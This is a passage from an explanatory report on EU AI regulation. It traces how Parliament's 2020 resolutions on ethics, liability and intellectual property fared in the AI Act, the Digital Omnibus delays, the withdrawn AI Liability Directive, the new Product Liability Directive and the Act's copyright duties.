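Under Parliament's draft, the tool meets the cumulative test because employment is a listed sector and recruitment a listed use. The national authority classifies it as high-risk, then checks whether a person can overrule the ranking, whether its scores can be explained, how much energy it uses and whether it is biased. A preference for men learned from past appointments would probably count as bias even under Parliament's narrow definition, since it reflects an old prejudice. The company gets its certificate if it corrects the fault; otherwise, the draft leaves the consequences to national law. A woman rejected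 by the tool can seek redress, and the whistleblower directive protects an engineer who reports the problem.

Under the Commission's proposal, the company concludes that its tool is high-risk because Annex III lists "screening or filtering applications". It sets up risk and quality management systems, examines its training data for possible biases, writes the technical documentation and designs the tool so that a recruiter can oversee it. It then checks its own work against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling it without any authority having examined it. The supermarket chain has to follow the instructions, monitor the tool's performance and keep its logs.

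If the company misses the bias toward men, a market surveillance authority can still discover it later, order a correction or withdrawal, and impose a fine. The proposal gives the rejected applicant no rights of her own. She can bring a case under discrimination law, but first she has to suspect that the software treated her unfairly, and the proposal doesn't require the chain to tell her that software ranked her. Parliament's version would have been slower and more expensive for the company, and quite possibly unworkable for the authority, but it would have given her more protection.

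### What came back in 2024, and what is now delayed

As co-legislator, Parliament could then pursue its requests again. It adopted its amendments to the proposal on 14 June 2023, and Parliament and the Council signed the final Act a year later, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*. The Act included several of Parliament's 2020 requests, usually in a narrower form.

| 2020 ethics resolution | 2024 Act |
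|---|---|
| Recital: public authorities should assess the effect on fundamental rights before deployment | Article 27: a duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Suspected breaches go to the national authority | Article 85: anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority |
| High-risk AI must be "easily explainable" | Article 86: people significantly affected by a decision based on most Annex III systems may ask for an explanation |
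| Whistleblower directive applies | Article 87: the same |

The chain must tell the rejected applicant that it uses the tool. She can ask what part the tool played in the decision, and complain if she thinks someone has broken the rules. The chain does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service.

The final law also restored political campaigns to the high-risk list, where Parliament's draft had put them. Annex III now covers AI meant to influence elections or how people vote, except for tools that only help with campaign logistics. The ban on social scoring now extends to private companies. The European Commission had told the Dutch Senate that legislators could consider this change. Military AI stayed outside the law, and environmental duties remained mostly voluntary. The law did not restore the certificate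 from a public authority, and makers still assess most Annex III systems themselves.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

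Danish Standards explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. In 2022 the European Commission assured the Dutch Senate that the standards would be ready by the time the law entered into force, which it did in August 2024. The Commission created the risk of delay when it chose product-safety law as its model, because that approach relies on standards bodies to work out the details.

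The Omnibus keeps the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also adds to the list of prohibited practices. Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

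The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the fundamental rights impact assessment. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect until those sections apply. For the company with the CV-screening tool, the duties begin in December 2027, more than seven years after Parliament asked for them.

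## The liability and intellectual property resolutions and what became of them

In October 2020, Parliament adopted resolutions on AI liability and intellectual property. The AI Act sets duties meant to prevent harm but has no rules on who must compensate a person injured by an AI system. The Commission answered Parliament's request for a liability law with a weaker proposal, which it later withdrew. The April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no copyright duties. Later amendments added them, although Parliament had not formally requested a law on that subject.

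### Why the operator should pay

Axel Voss argued that whoever controls a danger to the public should pay for the damage it does. In *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), a press release from his political group, the EPP, he said that those who deploy self-driving cars or parcel drones should pay even if they did nothing wrong, "much like the owner of a car or a dangerous animal".

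Voss wanted to change only part of liability law. Someone injured by a defective product could already claim from its maker under the Product Liability Directive, and a victim of hacking could sue the hacker under national law. In the April 2020 draft published by the European Parliament (2020), Voss identified a gap in claims against the people and companies that use AI. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract with the firm that runs it. Under ordinary fault-based rules, she has to prove that the firm was careless, which may be impossible if nobody can work out why the robot moved as it did.

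A car owner decides when to drive and can have the brakes repaired. The user of an AI system may have less control, since a supplier can change how it behaves with an overnight update. Voss's April draft placed liability only on the "deployer", but the European Parliament extended it to two kinds of operator:

- A **frontend operator** has some control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation.
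- A **backend operator** continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, and so also has some control over the risk.

In the robot's case, the delivery firm is the frontend operator, and a company that keeps updating the navigation software and maps is the backend operator. The pedestrian could claim the full amount from either of them. The one that paid could then recover a share from the other, based on how much control each had. If the backend operator also counted as a producer under the Product Liability Directive, the directive would generally apply to it instead.

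Parliament saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, which would have let a victim sue the system itself. It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

### Strict liability for a list that was blank

Parliament's draft regulation made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, so they had to pay compensation whether or not they were at fault. They could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The only general defence was force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control. Both kinds of operator also had to carry insurance to cover the compensation.

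The liability resolution defined "high-risk" more narrowly than the ethics resolution. A system qualified only if it operated autonomously and had a significant potential to cause harm in a way that was random and went "beyond what can reasonably be expected". A recital contrasts people on a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with a hospital patient who has agreed to surgery. A surgical robot would therefore probably not have been high-risk, although medical treatments were on the ethics resolution's list.

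Strict liability applied only to systems listed in an annex. The April 2020 draft had listed five: drones, vehicles with high or full automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. Parliament left the annex blank in the version it adopted. If the regulation had become law in that form, no operator would have been strictly liable until someone filled in the list. Parliament wanted the Commission to review the annex at least every six months and add systems by delegated act, but a company budgeting for insurance in 2020 could not tell whether it would need any.

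As a safeguard, members suggested that an unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm should also be subject to strict liability, but they put this in the resolution and not in the draft regulation. *AI and Civil Liability*, a legal commentary on the resolution, points out that Parliament did not say who would decide, or whether two incidents were enough.

For all other AI, the operator would be liable only if at fault, but the law would presume fault. An operator could rebut the presumption by showing that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge, even though the operator had taken reasonable precautions. It could also do so by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed updates. If a hacker had tampered with the system and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have to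 pay instead.

This was a large improvement for victims, because the operator usually knows far more than they do about what it did. According to the commentary, the help with evidence is still insufficient, since a layperson would need an expert to make sense of the system's data. Parliament's draft gave victims a right to information from the producer, but no right to an expert.

### The limits on compensation

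For high-risk AI, Parliament limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm. Immaterial harm, meaning harm such as distress that is neither bodily nor to property, counted only if it caused a verifiable economic loss.

If several victims' claims from one operation of a system together exceeded the limit, each payment would shrink in proportion. For example, if a driverless bus crashed and injured four people who each lost €1 million, their claims would total €4 million, twice the €2 million limit, so each person would receive €500,000. The April draft had set the limit for death and injury at €10 million, which would have covered all four claims.

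The adopted wording is inconsistent, however. Parliament changed the limit from a total for all victims to an amount for "an affected person", and a recital says that the regulation refers to the harm of a single person. But the rule on reducing payments still mentions "maximum total amounts", as it did in April. If the limit applied to each person, all four passengers would receive their full €1 million and the reduction rule would have almost no purpose. The calculation above follows the reduction rule as written, but a court might have had to choose between the two readings.

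*AI and Civil Liability* objects that the limits contradict the principle of full compensation. Compensation for harm from lower-risk AI would follow national law, which is generous in countries such as France and Belgium. A person injured there by a lower-risk system could therefore recover losses that a victim of high-risk AI could not, and an operator might face less financial risk from the more dangerous system.

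This is right about large losses but not about small ones. A passenger with a broken arm and a €20,000 claim is better off under strict liability, because the operator cannot avoid paying by proving it was careful. A limit also makes insurance easier to price, and Parliament worried that premiums would be prohibitively high while insurers had so little data. Victims could still bring a separate product liability claim if the system was defective.

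Parliament defended the low limits on the grounds that the Product Liability Directive deals with many products that share a defect, whereas its draft dealt with a single operation of one system. That directive let member states cap a producer's liability, but at no less than €70 million, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *New Product Liability Directive* (2023). Parliament's reasoning suits a pavement robot but not a traffic management system, which was on the April list and could cause dozens of crashes in one evening. For such cases Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds, but it rejected a publicly funded scheme at EU level.

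The commentary also finds the definition of a backend operator too narrow. A company that designs a system's features and runs its support service but buys the data from a broker might not qualify, because the definition joins all three elements with "and". This would have been easy to correct in a bill.

### The Commission's weaker version

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, and its *Liability Rules for Artificial Intelligence* presents the proposal as delivering on Parliament's request. The proposal came eleven months after the one-year deadline, although the Commission also had the option of including it in its work programme. The Commission had opened a public consultation on liability on 18 October 2021, two days before the deadline.

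The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) refers to the resolution several times and says that the directive "follows up on" it. That is a clearer acknowledgement than the ethics resolution received, but it is still hard to tell who influenced whom. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly chapter, describes a "striking resemblance" between Parliament's text and thinking in parts of the Commission. Parliament's terms "frontend operator" and "backend operator" had already appeared in a November 2019 report by the Commission's expert group on liability.

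The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. Its main stated reasons were that national legal traditions differed and that the kinds of AI that might justify strict liability were not yet widely available. Parliament had conceded that such technology was "still very rare". In the consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability with insurance, while most businesses called it disproportionate.

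Only help with proof remained, and it took two forms. First, if the victim had a plausible claim, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system, as defined in the AI Act, to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Second, once the victim had proved a relevant fault, the court could presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The defendant could rebut both presumptions.

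Parliament wanted courts to presume fault, whereas the Commission wanted victims to prove fault and courts to presume part of the causal chain. Suppose the delivery firm ignored an instruction to monitor its robot, which then hit the pedestrian. Under the Commission's proposal, she would have to prove that the firm had ignored the instruction, and the court could then presume that this caused the robot's wrong turn. If the firm had done everything properly, the proposed directive would not help her. Under Parliament's draft she would still be compensated, provided that robots were back on the list.

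The Commission's version was broader in one respect, since it covered any type of damage that national law compensates. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening tool could have used it to obtain evidence for a discrimination claim. Under Parliament's draft, she would have had to show a verifiable economic loss, which is difficult for someone who was never interviewed.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

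Parliament and the Council put the directive aside until they had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Voss, again the rapporteur, planned to publish his draft report in June 2025 and expected the full Parliament to vote in February 2026.

The Commission announced the withdrawal before he could do so, in the work programme it adopted on 11 February 2025. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach, as quoted in *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

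This was a prediction, since neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position. Poland, which then chaired the Council, wanted to continue, but the prediction had some basis. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest among governments. Some people involved also doubted that the directive was needed now that the Product Liability Directive would cover software. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it.

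The political climate had also changed. Sifted reports that the decision became public as an AI summit was ending in Paris, where US vice president JD Vance and many others argued that the EU should cut red tape. The summit may have prompted the decision, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to Kroet (2025). He argued that it would make business harder for European start-ups by leaving each country to set its own rules. He also rejected the view that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary. He was right that the two laws serve different purposes, since fining a company does not compensate a victim. His point about start-ups is weaker, because the directive would also have left each country to define fault.

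Some members of Parliament and some governments objected, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal in July 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The withdrawal became official in October. The proposal had fulfilled von der Leyen's promise to respond to Parliament's requests with legislation, and that promise did not rule out a later withdrawal.

### The law that survived

The Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive on the same day as the AI Liability Directive. Parliament and the Council adopted the Product Liability Directive in 2024 as Directive 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

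The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for defects even when they are not at fault, including defects caused by updates under their control. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data files. It removes the option for member states to cap liability, whereas Parliament's draft would have capped compensation.

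| Parliament's request in 2020 | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators of listed high-risk AI | Left to a later review | No, only for makers and certain others in the supply chain |
| Compulsory insurance | Left to a later review | No |
| Presumed fault for other AI | Only if a defendant refused to disclose evidence | Not needed, as fault is irrelevant; courts may presume a defect or its causal role |
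| Information from producers | By court order, for high-risk AI | By court order, for any product |
| Product liability for software | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Backend operators liable as producers | Outside its scope | Partly, if a product needs their digital service to work |

The pedestrian can therefore claim compensation from the robot's maker if the robot was defective, and perhaps from the company that supplied its maps. Any claim against the delivery firm still depends on national law. Voss identified this gap in April 2020, and EU law has not closed it.

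### Who owns what AI produces

The intellectual property resolution was less specific, since Parliament attached no draft law. Its central distinction was between works that people create with the help of AI and works that AI generates by itself. If a composer uses software to suggest harmonies, the song is AI-assisted. Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a statement from Séjourné's political group, describes existing law as adequate for AI-assisted works. A song that a system produces without any human creative choices is harder to fit into copyright law, which protects an author's own intellectual creation.

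The European Parliament opposed giving AI legal personality, partly because doing so might discourage human creators. It said that any rights should go only to people or companies that had created the work lawfully, and that they would need permission for any copyrighted material they used. EU law already had exceptions to the need for permission, including one dating from 2019 that let developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner had opted out.

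The distinction is less clear in practice than in the resolution. Someone may write a long prompt, choose one of fifty images and spend an hour retouching it. Parliament did not say how much of this makes the image a human work.

An inventor has to describe an invention fully in exchange for patent protection. This may be hard for some AI because its reasoning is so complex, according to a committee amendment of May 2020 on Parltrack. Parliament also wanted people to review each case when AI helped to register intellectual property rights or to decide who had infringed them.

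The Commission published an action plan on intellectual property in November 2020, five weeks after the vote. The plan distinguished between AI-assisted and AI-generated creations, and said that AI systems should not be treated as authors or inventors. Both of these main positions on AI match Parliament's, but five weeks is a short time to write a policy. AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* lists other aims that the two texts shared, such as harmonised standards and balanced protection. The Commission had also ordered a study from Hartmann, Allan, Hugenholtz and colleagues, which *AI and EU Intellectual Property Policy* (2020) quotes. They examined copyright and patents for AI used in weather science, journalism and drug research, and saw no need for immediate major changes to the law.

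### Copyright enters the AI Act

The Commission saw no need for copyright duties in its April 2021 proposal either. The situation changed with the arrival of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or music after training on enormous numbers of existing works. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its amendments. In June 2023 members voted to require developers of such systems to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train them.

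Article 53 of the final Act places two copyright-related duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

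These duties fall short of the permission Parliament called for in 2020. A novelist who has not opted out still has no general right to refuse the use of her book for training, and a developer need not disclose in its summary whether it used the book. But the duties let her object in advance, which developers must respect, and give her some information about where the training data came from.

Parliament returned to the subject in March 2026 with another own-initiative resolution, with Voss as rapporteur. Members asked for fuller disclosure of the works used in training and fair payment for their creators, and said that copyright should not protect content generated entirely by AI. They also wanted courts to presume that a developer had used a protected work if it failed to meet its transparency duties. Voss had proposed a similar solution for victims of AI accidents, who, like the creators,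 have to prove facts that only the other side can know.
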